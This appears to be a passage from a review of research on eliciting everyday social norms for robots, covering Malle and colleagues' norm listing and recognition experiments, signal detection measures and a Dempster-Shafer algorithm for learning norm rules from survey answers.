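"Appropriate" is the broadest of these words and the closest to descriptive, since behavior can seem inappropriate just because it is unusual. Krupka and Weber narrowed it by telling respondents that it meant "consistent with moral or proper social behavior". Surveys that don't define the word probably measure a mixture of descriptive and injunctive norms, though mostly injunctive ones.

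A single word can affect how people answer a survey about norms. To prepare their last experiment, Cialdini and colleagues asked 95 students to rate how "normative" various behaviors were, from 1 (extremely) through 5 (somewhat) to 9 (not at all). Not littering scored 4.25, close to "somewhat normative", although the researchers describe the norm against littering as widely held. The questionnaire defined norms as beliefs about appropriate conduct, but some students may still have read "normative" as "normal" and thought of all the litter they had seen.

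Other evidence on wording is mixed. In only one experiment did Deutchman and colleagues ask both whether most people would approve of a behavior and whether others think one should do it. Learning how common the behavior was shifted the two answers by 30 and 28 points. This suggests that the verb matters less when a question is clearly about other people's views. But Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), in *Language matters*, found in two studies with 2,903 people that compliance with a message depended on which expression it used, though researchers had treated "should", "appropriate" and "approved" as interchangeable. Their result is about following a message rather than reporting a norm, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

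"Supposed to" and "not allowed" are the most useful pair of wordings for a robot that needs to know what to do and what to avoid, because the answers are already prescriptions and prohibitions. Malle and colleagues chose these wordings when they asked people to list the norms of everyday places, and checked them against alternatives such as "required" and "forbidden".

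## Listing the norms of a setting

In their 2015 proposal that robots need a norm capacity, Malle and colleagues also argued that people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured form, activate them according to context and keep updating them. They considered two models of how context activates norms, both described earlier as options for a robot. Either recognizing the setting activates its whole set of norms, or individual features of the scene each activate their own.

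Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, give an example that could involve both norms tied to a single feature and norms tied to a whole setting. A phone rings in a library, and the phone's owner whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside. The norm of answering a call seems to depend on one feature, the ringing phone, and would apply almost anywhere. The norms that forbid a phone conversation and permit a brief whisper belong to the library.

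In 2019 Malle and colleagues suggested that the two processes could help each other. Conspicuous objects or people would trigger a few norms that narrow down the setting, and a guess about the setting would then direct attention to features that could confirm it. This works only if most norms belong to one setting or a few. The norm of checking out one's books suggests a library, for example, but the norm against stealing applies in too many settings to help identify one.

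They expected norms to form a network, with the most widely shared norms at the core and the others at the periphery. A link between two norms would represent the probability that both come to mind in the same setting. DARPA (2017), the US military research agency that funded part of this work, also described norms as bundles linked by context, and said that nobody yet knew how to build them into computer systems.

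To test these ideas, the researchers needed people to describe norms in their own words. They used Tversky and Hemenway's listing method, but asked about norms instead of appropriate activities.

### The norm generation task

In the norm generation task, people see a picture of a setting and type every norm that comes to mind. For their 2021 paper, Malle and colleagues started with 40 settings typical of contemporary life. They kept only public settings, which are the most likely to have shared norms, and balanced natural with human-made places and work with recreation. The final pictures showed a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom in one set, and a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library in the other.

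They recruited 121 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analyzed the answers of 119. After a practice round, each person saw the four pictures of one set in random order. Each picture went through the same steps:

1. A sentence told the person for two seconds which role to adopt, such as being a farm worker.
2. The picture appeared, with a question below it. Depending on the group, this was "What are you supposed to do here?", "What are you allowed to do here?" or "What are you not allowed to do here?"
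3. The person typed as many answers as possible in up to 60 seconds.

Everyone answered the same question for all four pictures. Specifying a role kept the answers comparable, since otherwise some people would have listed a waiter's duties for the restaurant and others a customer's.

Two coders then grouped answers that meant nearly the same thing. "Be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk" became one norm, but "serve customers" and "deliver food" stayed separate. The coders agreed with each other more than 80% of the time. The researchers could now calculate the consensus on each norm, meaning the share of people who named it for a given scene and question. Three questions and two sets of pictures make six groups, so each share comes from only about 20 people. (A later section discusses how precise such shares are.)

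### What people listed

The table shows the main results of this first study. Its last two columns cover only the ten norms that people named most often for each scene.

| Question | Norms listed per scene | Average consensus on a top-ten norm | Top-ten norms found in one scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed to (prescriptions) | 6.37 | 37% | 87.5% |
| Allowed (permissions) | 7.03 | 38% | 82.5% |
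| Not allowed (prohibitions) | 4.95 | 27% | 48.8% |

People typed two thirds of their answers in the first 30 seconds, and most stopped before the minute was up, so lack of time probably didn't keep the lists short. Length didn't explain the gap between prohibitions and prescriptions either. Both took about the same number of words, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for length.

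Consensus averaged 37% but fell steeply from the most common prescriptions to the less common ones. In a 2020 chapter that presents the same task to robot designers, Malle and colleagues report that on average 77% of people named a scene's most common prescription, but fewer than 20% named the tenth most common. The chapter attributes the decline to the open-ended question, which leaves each person free to report any of a wide range of norms. People may therefore leave out "be quiet" even if they think one should be quiet.

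Prohibitions had a lower consensus than prescriptions. This seems to be because people think of fewer prohibitions rather than because their ideas of what is forbidden are more idiosyncratic. If 37% of people on average name each of the ten most common prescriptions, a typical person names 3.7 of them in a list of about 6.4. The same calculation for prohibitions gives 2.7 in a list of about 5. In both cases, a little over half of a person's list consists of top-ten norms. These figures are approximate, because some people may have typed one norm in two wordings.

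Prescriptions and prohibitions differ more in how specific they are to a scene. Of the 80 top-ten prescriptions, ten for each of eight scenes, 70 appeared in only one scene, and the other ten were five norms that each appeared in two. Only 39 of the 80 prohibitions appeared in a single scene. In the 2020 chapter's count, which differs slightly, one prohibition made the top ten in five of the eight scenes. The repeated prohibitions were presumably rules that apply nearly everywhere, such as not stealing or not damaging things.

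If a robot's designers can ask only one question per setting, "What are you allowed to do here?" is a poor choice. Half of the prescriptions that ranked in a scene's top five were missing from the top permissions for the same scene. A complete list of permissions would include them, since people may do whatever they must do, but people probably took the question to be about their options, not their duties.

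### Which norms come first

People tended to list widely shared norms early. The correlation between a norm's consensus and its position in the list was −0.26, which is weak, since it means that one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Sarathy and colleagues give concrete examples from an earlier report on the task, with 100 participants. These are the seven actions that people most often listed as allowed in a library, sorted by how early they came up:

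| Allowed in a library | Average position in the list | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 1.8 | 68% |
| Reading | 2.1 | 84% |
| Sitting | 3.1 | 47% |
| Checking out books | 4.4 | 47% |
| Using computers | 5.3 | 32% |
| Learning | 6.0 | 32% |
| Being quiet | 7.5 | 32% |

If the order were random, the average position would be 4.2. (The percentages fit a group of 19 people, in which one person more or less changes a share by five points.)

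Silence is the best-known library norm, and the Dutch students in the library experiments strongly endorsed it, yet it comes last in this list. This is surely because people were asked what is permitted, and nobody needs permission to be quiet. A norm can therefore rank high or low depending on which type of norm people are asked for, and a designer who wants to know how important silence is should look at the prescriptions.

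Malle and colleagues take the order of the answers as a hint that norms have a structure with a core, but they admit that they have no direct evidence for a network beyond this correlation. The same order could arise without any links between norms if the norms most strongly connected to the scene came to mind first. The lists also don't favor either of the two models from 2015. Each picture showed a whole setting with its usual features, so people would list the same norms whether they recognized the place or reacted to single features. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to show features out of place, such as library shelves in a bar, and see whether people still list silence.

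### Other wordings and a larger sample

"Not allowed" contains a negation, which takes longer to process, so people might have listed fewer prohibitions only because the question was harder. Malle and colleagues checked this in a replication that asked what is "forbidden" instead, with 120 people per norm type and 30 seconds per picture. Again people listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed less on them and repeated them more across scenes. For prescriptions, the words "should", "obligated" and "required" produced consistent results. The 2021 paper gives almost no figures for the replication, so it is unclear whether the gap was as large as before.

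People might list more prescriptions than prohibitions only because "supposed to" is milder than "not allowed" or "forbidden", and mild expectations are more numerous than strict rules. If so, asking what is "required" should have reduced the advantage of prescriptions, but the summary reports no such effect. This answers only half of the objection, because the researchers didn't ask about mild prohibitions. Asking what people frown upon in a restaurant might produce a much longer list than asking what is forbidden there.

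The replication also included two questions that were not about norms, one about what people would want to do in the setting and one about what comes to mind when they see it. The list of wants overlapped with the prescriptions but was clearly different. The associations differed even more from the prescriptions. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions had a counterpart among the ten most common associations. So the norms people list reflect more than their wishes or the words they connect with a picture.

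A third comparison, with the question "What do people usually do here?", would have been useful. Without it, the lists may still contain descriptive norms. For example, reading is what a library is for, and it was the action that people most often listed as allowed there, but visitors don't demand it of one another. If it also appears among the things one is "supposed to" do, that entry doesn't meet the group's own definition of a norm. For robots, this problem matters less with prohibitions, since few people would call an action forbidden merely because it is unusual.

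### Why people think of fewer prohibitions

Psychologists had reason to expect the opposite result, because bad things generally affect people more than good ones (the negativity effect). If prohibitions mark actions as bad, they should be closely tied to their settings and easy to recall.

Malle and colleagues explain the result by the different uses of prescriptions and prohibitions. People entering a place need to know what to do, so it helps if the place brings its prescriptions to mind. A prohibition is useful only when someone is considering the prohibited action. Visitors to a beach would waste effort recalling everything they must not do there, since they would never have thought of doing most of it. A beach may need an explicit rule against nudity, because some beaches permit it, but not one against murder. If prohibitions come to mind only when the prohibited action comes up, they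 will be less closely tied to particular places, so people will find them harder to list and will agree less on the ones they do list.

The Experimental Philosophy Blog cites experimental evidence for a related point about decisions. People usually don't consider and reject options that violate a norm, because those options never occur to them. A library visitor who never thinks of juggling has no reason to recall that it is forbidden. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the participants in the listing task were not deciding what to do. They were asked to look for forbidden actions and still found fewer.

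Two other explanations are possible, but each has problems. People may have left out prohibitions that seemed too obvious to mention, but then the ones they listed should have been specific to their settings, and about half recurred in other settings. People may also have picked different prohibitions because, as the 2020 chapter notes, the number of possible prohibitions is practically unlimited. That would explain low agreement but not short lists, and the prohibitions people listed were about as conventional as their prescriptions, as calculated above.

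The choice of scenes is a more serious concern. None of the eight is especially dangerous, except perhaps the cave. Malle and colleagues concede that high-risk settings might activate more prohibitions, and that these might be more specific and more widely agreed on, but they expect prescriptions to keep their advantage across everyday settings overall. This seems plausible for homes and offices. It is less clear for a hospital, where a robot could do serious harm and staff learn many prohibitions in training. Nobody seems to have run the task there.

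### How much depends on the method

The results depend heavily on how coders group the answers. Suppose 20 people list the norms of a library. Eight type "be quiet", five type "don't talk" and three type "whisper". Coders who treat these answers as one norm get a consensus of 80%, while coders who keep them apart get three norms with 40%, 25% and 15%. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because whispering is a way of being quiet but also a way of talking.

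In their earlier report, Sarathy and colleagues used a stricter rule than the 2021 paper and counted even "listening" and "listening to music" as different. On the jogging path, they listed running (87%) and jogging (53%) as separate permissions, though a robot would hardly need to distinguish the two.

Merging answers more freely raises consensus, but it can lower context specificity. If "keep your voice down" in a restaurant counts as the same norm as "be quiet" in a library, that norm is not unique to either setting. The high specificity figures therefore depend partly on how finely the coders divided the answers and how many norms per scene the researchers counted. If they counted only the top ten, a norm that ranks tenth in one scene and eleventh in another counts as unique. In 2019 Malle and colleagues reported 95% for prescriptions, against 87.5% in the 2021 paper. These choices don't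 easily explain the gap between prescriptions and prohibitions, however, since the coders would have had to treat the two types differently.

The eight scenes were also very different from one another, so people would naturally list different norms for, say, a cave and a boardroom. A hospital robot would have to tell a patient's room from a waiting room or a corridor, and these probably share many more norms. Malle and colleagues point out that even similar places, such as formal and informal restaurants, have their own norms, but this doesn't show how many norms differ. Until someone repeats the task with similar settings, the 87.5% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

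The study probably also found more consensus because it covered only public places, which the researchers chose for their shared norms. Rules in private homes differ between households, so a survey of strangers would find less agreement about them, and the average might not describe any actual family.

The respondents were American online workers, about 35 years old on average and 82% white, so their lists describe the norms of one broad community as its members remember them. Probably few of them had harvested vegetables for a living or sat in a boardroom, so their lists for these scenes may show what outsiders imagine. Aarts and Dijksterhuis concluded that people can know a place's norms without going there often, but they studied libraries and restaurants, which most people have heard a lot about.

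Finally, each scene had only one role, so a designer who wants the norms for patients, visitors and nurses has to run the task three times. *NormBank* (2023), a later collection of norms for computers to learn from, reversed the procedure. Its workers saw a setting and a behavior, such as asking for a toothbrush at a dentist's office, and specified the conditions under which the behavior would be expected, for example that the person is the dentist or the office manager. They received a bonus of 18 cents for each condition they added. This collects differences between roles much more efficiently. But the instructions explained "expected" as predicted or required, which mixes what people usually do with what they should do. The method also needs behaviors to start from, and free listing is a good way to find them.

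### Manuals, interviews and other sources

Even a perfect survey of the public would miss what only insiders know. An online worker who imagines being a nurse would probably list being kind and washing one's hands, but not the correct way to prepare the skin for an injection. Malle and colleagues would therefore add manuals, training materials and interviews to the survey. They call the result a Starting Norm Base and don't consider it complete.

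Training materials and manuals are likely to contain many official prohibitions, which are the norms that free listing is worst at finding. They are less useful for unwritten norms, such as not discussing a patient's diagnosis within earshot of a roommate's visitors. Interviews can uncover these, especially if the interviewer asks about mistakes that new staff make, because this prompts people to think of actions they would not otherwise consider.

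Posted signs help too, but Malle and colleagues point out that communities display very few of their laws. A sign also doesn't show whether anyone follows it. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a newcomer to a library who sees someone eating in an armchair below a sign forbidding food and drink. A robot that had learned only from the sign would know the rule, but not how strictly the library enforces it or how visitors would react to a reminder.

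According to the 2019 paper, legal and moral norms should also go into the starting list, whether or not survey respondents mention them. This is sensible because a respondent can leave out the rule against harming patients, which is obvious to any human nurse, but a robot will not have it unless someone adds it.

Free listing is a good starting point for prescriptions. The 2020 chapter argues that a robot must know the prescriptions for every setting it enters, because people think of these norms immediately and will hold the robot to them. Designers can't rely on free listing for prohibitions, so they should take candidates from documents and from the actions the robot can physically perform, then ask people about each action directly.

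## How quickly and consistently people recognize a setting's norms

Malle's group also used a norm recognition task, in which people see a setting and a series of actions and say whether each action falls under a norm there. They don't have to think of any norms themselves.

The task also measures how long people take to answer. DARPA said in 2017 that norms are activated "extremely quickly", and its program manager Reza Ghanadan said that people notice violations very quickly. The recognition data support this much better for prescriptions and permissions than for prohibitions.

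### How the task works

For the 2021 paper, Malle and colleagues recruited 360 people online and paid them $0.75 each. Every participant answered a single question throughout:

- Prescriptions: "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Should you do this here?"
- Permissions: "Are you allowed to do this here?" or "Are you permitted to do this here?"
- Prohibitions: "Are you not allowed to do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?"

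Participants saw four of the eight pictures from the listing task, one at a time, with the question below. Fourteen actions then appeared one by one in random order. The participant pressed one key for "yes" or another for "no", which brought up the next action. There was no time limit and no feedback.

Seven of the actions were local, meaning that they were among those people had listed most often for that scene and type of norm. The other seven were nonlocal, meaning that people had often listed them for other scenes. Sarathy and colleagues, who reported what appears to be the same experiment in 2017, give the full set for what is allowed in a library. The local actions were the seven listed most often, from studying to being quiet. The nonlocal ones were eating (listed for the beach), walking (cave), listening (boardroom), filling boxes (vegetable harvest), washing hands (public restroom),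 running (jogging path) and talking (restaurant).

Nonlocal actions in this design are ordinary norms somewhere else, so people can't reject them just for being odd. But the researchers had to leave out nonlocal actions that were easy to confuse with a local one, and some that would have been absurd outside their usual setting, such as checking out books in a public restroom. To fill the gaps, they used some nonlocal actions in more than one scene.

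### Answers and response times

| Type of norm | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions | Time to say "yes", local | Time to say "yes", nonlocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

People distinguished local from nonlocal actions for all three types of norm, but the gap was 44 percentage points for prescriptions and only 15 for prohibitions. They accepted local prescriptions 243 milliseconds faster than nonlocal ones, but accepted local prohibitions 148 milliseconds more slowly than nonlocal ones.

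The response times include reading the action and pressing a key. In the 2003 library experiments, people needed a little over half a second just to decide whether a string of letters was a word. The comparison is rough because the equipment and language were different, but it suggests that judging a familiar prescription takes perhaps another half second.

"No" answers were slower than "yes" answers, averaging 1443 milliseconds for prescriptions, 1715 for permissions and 1779 for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues suggest that rejecting a permission is slow because it amounts to calling the action prohibited, and people process prohibitions slowly. Wording explains only a small part of why prohibitions are slow. Questions using "not allowed" took about 100 milliseconds longer than those using "forbidden", but both took much longer than any of the questions about prescriptions or permissions.

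### From speed to activation

Malle and colleagues infer from these times what was already in people's minds. If a picture of a library alone brings the norm of being quiet to mind, then when the words "being quiet" appear, the person only has to match them to that norm. Otherwise, the person has to search memory for whether the action falls under a norm in this place, which takes time. Scenes that activate their norms should therefore produce faster "yes" answers to local actions than to nonlocal ones.

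This is what happened with prescriptions and permissions. For prohibitions, the researchers conclude that people check each action only when it comes up, whether or not it is local, which fits their explanation of why people list few prohibitions. They compare the way settings activate prescriptions to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the possibilities for action that people perceive in their surroundings. Just as a chair looks like something to sit on, a row of bookshelves might look like a place to be quiet.

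The inference is reasonable, but the speed advantage could have other causes. One is that people decide faster when the decision is easy. Almost everyone accepted the local prescriptions and only half accepted the nonlocal ones, so even people who said "yes" to a nonlocal action may have hesitated. This can't be the whole explanation, because people accepted local prohibitions more often than nonlocal ones but took longer to do so. A fairer test would use only actions that nearly everyone accepts, both where they are local and where they are not.

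Word association is another possible explanation. People associate "reading" with "library" whether or not anyone demands reading there, and an associated word is easier to recognize. Associations and norms were quite different in the listing task, but associations could still have affected speed. The researchers could have checked by asking about the same actions with a question that isn't about norms, such as "Could you do this here?"

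Even if the norms were already active, the picture may not have activated them automatically. The library picture in the 2003 study, for example, had no reliable effect on people who didn't expect to visit the library. Here, the question stayed on the screen, so participants knew which type of norm to think about. They also had plenty of time, since they had been looking at the scene for around 15 seconds by the last of the 14 actions.

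Comparing the first action in each scene with the later ones would show how soon the speed advantage for local prescriptions appears. Another test would be to give people a memory task at the same time. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), deeply ingrained norms continue to guide people even when their attention is taxed. If so, the advantage should persist during the memory task.

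Malle and colleagues could not readily explain why participants judged local prohibitions more slowly than nonlocal ones. Repeating nonlocal actions across scenes might have contributed. A participant who had already judged "stealing" in one scene would read it faster in the next and probably give the same answer. The researchers spread the repetitions evenly over the three types of norm, so they would have sped up nonlocal answers for all three. The true advantage for local prescriptions would then be larger than the measured 243 milliseconds, and local prohibitions would appear slower even if there were no real difference.

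### Measuring how well people tell norms apart

A person who says "yes" to everything accepts every local norm but hasn't distinguished anything. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell two kinds of items apart from a general tendency to say "yes". Here the signal is a local norm. H is the share of local actions a person accepts (hits), and F is the share of nonlocal actions accepted (false alarms). The measure of discrimination is

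d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 98% gives about 2. If a person accepts both kinds of action equally often, d′ is 0. The group rates in the table give:

- Prescriptions: z(0.95) − z(0.51) = 1.645 − 0.025 = 1.62
- Prohibitions: z(0.83) − z(0.68) = 0.954 − 0.468 = 0.49

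Under the theory's assumptions, a person who saw one local and one nonlocal prescription side by side would pick out the local one about 87% of the time. With prohibitions, they would be right 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Malle and colleagues report average d′ values of 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. The prescription value is lower than 1.62 partly because they calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged, which generally gives a different result from calculating d′ from the average rates. Someone who accepts all 28 local actions has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to replace that rate with a slightly lower one. The rates in the table are also estimates from a statistical model, which tend to be somewhat more extreme than plain averages.

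Small differences in rates near 100% change d′ a lot. A hit rate of 93% instead of 95% would lower d′ to 1.45. The same is true for permissions, where the 2021 rates of 98% and 65% give a d′ of 1.67, while the 97.2% and 66.1% reported in 2017 give 1.50, almost exactly the 1.49 that Sarathy and colleagues state.

The meaning of the low d′ for prohibitions is less clear. Malle and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty telling local from nonlocal prohibitions. They reject the explanation that people accepted nonlocal prohibitions because many of them, such as a rule against stealing, apply nearly everywhere. They do so because d′ was low and people were less inclined to say "yes" to prohibitions than to prescriptions (bias of 0.71 against 0.37, where lower means more inclined to say "yes").

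This argument is weak because answering "yes" to noise is a mistake in a typical detection experiment, but someone who says that stealing is forbidden in a library is right. If many nonlocal prohibitions do apply, d′ will be low even if everyone answers perfectly.

The bias figures don't settle the question either. They appear to be values of β, which moves toward 1 whenever d′ is small, and I can reproduce the figure for prohibitions from the group rates. People said "yes" to about 76% of the prohibitions they saw and 73% of the prescriptions, so they were no more reluctant to say "yes" to prohibitions. To settle the question, researchers would need to know independently which nonlocal prohibitions apply in a scene, for example by asking librarians or restaurant managers.

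### How close to unanimous people are

Sarathy and colleagues describe people as "almost unanimous" in affirming a setting's most important norms, and Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that participants recognized local prescriptions nearly unanimously. People also agree on many norms that they don't think to mention. When asked to list what is allowed in a library, only 32% of people included being quiet, but participants in the recognition task accepted the library's local actions as permitted 99% of the time.

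However, the claim doesn't hold for prohibitions. On average, one in six participants denied that a local prohibition applied, even though it was one of the prohibitions people had listed most often. Several features of the experiment also made agreement look higher than it would be for a setting's norms in general.

The researchers selected the local actions because many people had already listed them for the same pictures. The 95% therefore measures agreement on a scene's seven best-known prescriptions, and is a poor guide to agreement on less well-known ones. It is also an average for single norms. If people judged each action independently, only about 70% would accept all seven prescriptions for a scene, and 27% all seven prohibitions. These shares would be higher if someone who rejects one norm is more likely to reject others, which is probably the case. But a robot that follows a whole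 list would still meet less agreement on the list than on each item.

The researchers also excluded participants based partly on their answers. Of the 350 people who finished, they removed 11 because most of their answers took less than 0.4 seconds or more than 5 seconds. They then removed 17 others who had said "yes" to 5 or fewer of the 28 local actions. Including these 17 would have lowered the overall acceptance rate for local norms from 94% to about 90%. If all 17 had been in the prohibition group, that group's rate would have fallen from 83% to about 74%.

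Removing the 17 was probably justified. Someone pressing keys at random would say "yes" about 14 times, and nobody scored between 6 and 14, so the 17 had more likely misunderstood the question or mixed up the keys. In that case, many of them may have agreed with everyone else. But the rule would also have removed anyone who sincerely rejected most of the norms, so the remaining data can't be used to show that such people are rare.

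The eight scenes were also the familiar, distinct ones from the listing task. People might agree less about a coworking space or a hospital corridor, whose purpose is less obvious.

Finally, participants accepted about half of the nonlocal prescriptions, an average that is consistent with either strong agreement or none. For example, the library's nonlocal permissions had an acceptance rate of 43%, equivalent to three out of seven. Everyone may have accepted walking, listening and washing hands and rejected the other four, or people may have been divided over each of the seven. Only the acceptance rates for each action could show which is closer to the truth. The overall average would also have been lower if the researchers had kept the absurd combinations, such as checking out books in a restroom.

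In the 2020 proposal by Malle and colleagues, each context activates a limited set of norms, and the robot treats all other actions as irrelevant there. But if people accept half of the prescriptions that others listed only for different places, a set limited to the norms people listed for that setting will leave out many they would endorse when asked. Designers should therefore run a recognition survey that includes norms from other settings, and add those that most people accept.

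### Tests with other scenes

In 2021 Malle and colleagues mentioned an ongoing replication with entirely new scenes, in which people were equally slow to accept local and nonlocal prohibitions. This suggests that the reversal in the original data came from the particular materials used. The researchers don't seem to have published the full results. Co-author Vivienne Chi's CV (2024) lists a manuscript with Malle on a model of norm activation as in preparation. The 2020 chapter reports similar results from 100 participants, but it used four of the same scenes, and its data may overlap with those of the larger study.

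Brain recordings provide separate evidence about speed and cover many more settings. *Sensitivity to social norm violation is related to political orientation* describes a task that Mu and colleagues developed in 2015. It presents 34 behaviors in three situations each, such as yelling at a rock concert, on the metro and in a library. Because the same behavior appears in all three situations, differences in word length or familiarity can't explain the results. For a French version, the researchers had to adjust six scenarios to fit life in Quebec.

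Mu and colleagues recorded the brain activity of Chinese and American participants while they judged such scenarios. According to *Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation*, inappropriate behavior produced a stronger N400, an electrical response that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a stimulus, and later studies confirmed this. *Residential Mobility Decreases Neural Responses to Social Norm Violation* measured the effect between 250 and 450 milliseconds. The brain therefore seems to register inappropriate behavior about a second before people in the recognition task pressed a key to mark an action as forbidden.

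These studies support DARPA's claim that people notice violations quickly, but they don't necessarily show that people recognize a norm that quickly. The N400 also responds to unexpected things, so it may show only that yelling in a library is unusual. Participants also had time to think about the place beforehand. In *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, they read the name of a place and then saw a picture of it for two seconds before the behavior appeared. And because participants judge how inappropriate a behavior is, the task can't show whether prescriptions come to mind faster than prohibitions.

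The slow answers about prohibitions are compatible with the fast brain responses, because noticing that something is wrong is different from deciding whether a rule forbids it. If the two are different, bystanders would probably notice right away when a robot did something out of place, even if few could have stated the rule beforehand.

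## Learning rules from uncertain reports

To use the partly conflicting yes and no answers from a recognition survey, a robot needs rules and some indication of how far it can trust each one. In 2017 Sarathy and colleagues published the first algorithm that learned the norms of particular settings from survey answers. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle then tested it on simulated agents that move from one setting to another in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*.

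### The form of a rule

A rule in this system has a context, an operator, an action and an interval:

[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet)

In words, if X is in a library, then X is obligated to be quiet, and the degree of support for this rule lies between 0.9 and 1. O stands for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permissible, which correspond to prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. Sarathy and colleagues give five such rules for a library, with intervals they made up as an illustration.

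| Rule for someone in a library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Must be quiet | [0.9, 1] |
| May read | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Must not yell | [0.9, 1] |
| Must talk | [0, 0.3] |
| Must not talk | [0.3, 0.6] |

The middle of an interval indicates how far the evidence favors the rule, and its width indicates how much evidence is missing. The intervals for "must talk" and "must not talk" are both 0.3 wide, although the researchers describe the first as tight and the second as wider. The intervals differ because the evidence clearly counts against "must talk" but is mixed on "must not talk".

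The definition of a norm by Malle and colleagues includes community, prevalence and deontic force, but the format records none of these. The interval measures the strength of the evidence for a rule, which is easy to mistake for deontic force. An interval of [0.9, 1] on "must be quiet" means there is strong evidence that silence is required, but the requirement itself could still be mild. A robot choosing between two conflicting norms would need a separate number for how strongly people demand each one.

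### Dempster-Shafer theory

The intervals come from a theory of evidence that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) explains the idea with the example of a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9. Betty tells him that a limb fell on his car. If she is reliable, a limb did fall, but her statement may be true even if she isn't. Her testimony therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and 0 that none did, with the remaining 0.1 uncommitted.

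Ordinary probability would require the two numbers to add up to 1. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, show why this can be a problem. Suppose a patient's jaundice has four possible causes, and the doctor has no evidence about which is responsible. Giving each cause a probability of 25% makes the doctor's ignorance look the same as knowledge that the four are equally likely. Dempster-Shafer theory instead assigns all the belief to the set of four causes and none to any single one.

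The theory has three main terms:

- **Mass** is a share of the total evidence, which adds up to 1. It can go to one possibility or to a set of possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish.
- **Belief** in a claim is the sum of all mass that supports it. This is the lower end of the interval.
- **Plausibility** is 1 minus the belief in the claim's opposite. This is the upper end, because it includes all mass that doesn't contradict the claim.

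### Ten people and one rule

Suppose a designer asks ten people whether a visitor is required to be quiet in a patient's room. Seven say yes, one says no and two are unsure. If each person counts equally, the masses are:

- required: 0.7
- not required: 0.1
- either (unsure): 0.2

Belief in the rule is 0.7 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the interval is [0.7, 0.9]. A designer who wanted a single percentage would have to choose between 70% (seven out of ten) and 88% (seven of the eight who had an opinion). The interval avoids this choice because it covers every way the two unsure people might decide.

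More reports can move the interval in either direction. The table continues the example with invented answers.

| Reports | Required | Not required | Unsure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten people | 7 | 1 | 2 | [0.70, 0.90] |
| Ten more, all with an opinion | 15 | 3 | 2 | [0.75, 0.85] |
| Ten more instead, mostly unsure | 10 | 2 | 8 | [0.50, 0.90] |

The usual way to handle a source that is not fully reliable is to discount it. According to *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017), one multiplies each mass by the source's reliability and moves the rest to "either". Suppose the first ten people had never visited a hospital, and the designer gives their answers a reliability of 0.5. The masses become 0.35 for "required", 0.05 for "not required" and 0.6 for "either", and the interval widens to [0.35, 0.95]. The percentage of people who answered "required" would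 still be 70%.

It is hard to decide how reliable each source is. The same paper describes a method that rates sources lower the more they conflict with the others. This makes sense for sensors that measure the same object but is risky for norms. If night nurses follow different norms from the day staff, the method would rate the nurses as unreliable merely because there are fewer of them.

### Why the algorithm does not simply pool witnesses

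Dempster also proposed a rule for combining evidence from independent sources. In Shafer's example, if Betty and an equally reliable friend, Sally, both report the fallen limb, the degree of belief rises to 0.99, since their report could be wrong only if both were unreliable. If they contradict each other, each account gets a degree of belief of 9/19.

Dempster's rule suits witnesses to a single event, but it gives strange results for a survey. Treating each of the ten people above as a witness with a reliability of 0.5 produces an interval of about [0.98, 0.99] for the requirement to be quiet. The one person who disagreed barely affects the result, even though a robot might well meet someone like that on the ward. The designer wants to know how widely the community holds a norm, so more agreement on one side shouldn't hide disagreement on the other.

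The 2017 algorithm therefore uses a later method, evidence filtering, which takes a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence. Sarathy and colleagues chose it because it lets earlier evidence keep some weight and handles conflicting evidence better.

### The learning procedure

The data came from the recognition task. For each setting, the algorithm received six candidate rules of the same type, such as "in a library, one may read", each about a different one of the task's 14 actions. The researchers call a group of rules with the same context and operator a norm frame.

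Each participant's answers form a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each action the participant said was allowed. The format also has a symbol for "unknown" and a weight for how reliable the source is. With six actions there are 64 possible strings, and the theory treats each as a possible state of the community's norms. In principle this can capture links between norms, such as the fact that people who forbid talking also forbid yelling. But the algorithm outputs a separate interval for each norm, so the links don't appear in the result.

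The algorithm then does the following:

1. It starts every rule at [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance.
2. It takes one participant's string and works out what that string implies for each rule.
3. It moves each rule's interval part of the way toward the new evidence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next participant, and returns the final intervals.

For the second step, it uses a formula from Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*. If N is the norm and d is the participant's string, then

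Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Here N ∩ d means that the string is right and the norm holds, and d \ N means that the string is right and the norm doesn't hold. A matching formula gives the plausibility. Fagin and Halpern derived both formulas by finding the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with the evidence. Both formulas give 1 for a clear yes and 0 for a clear no. If the participant didn't answer, they give 0 and 1, which is the ignorance interval again.

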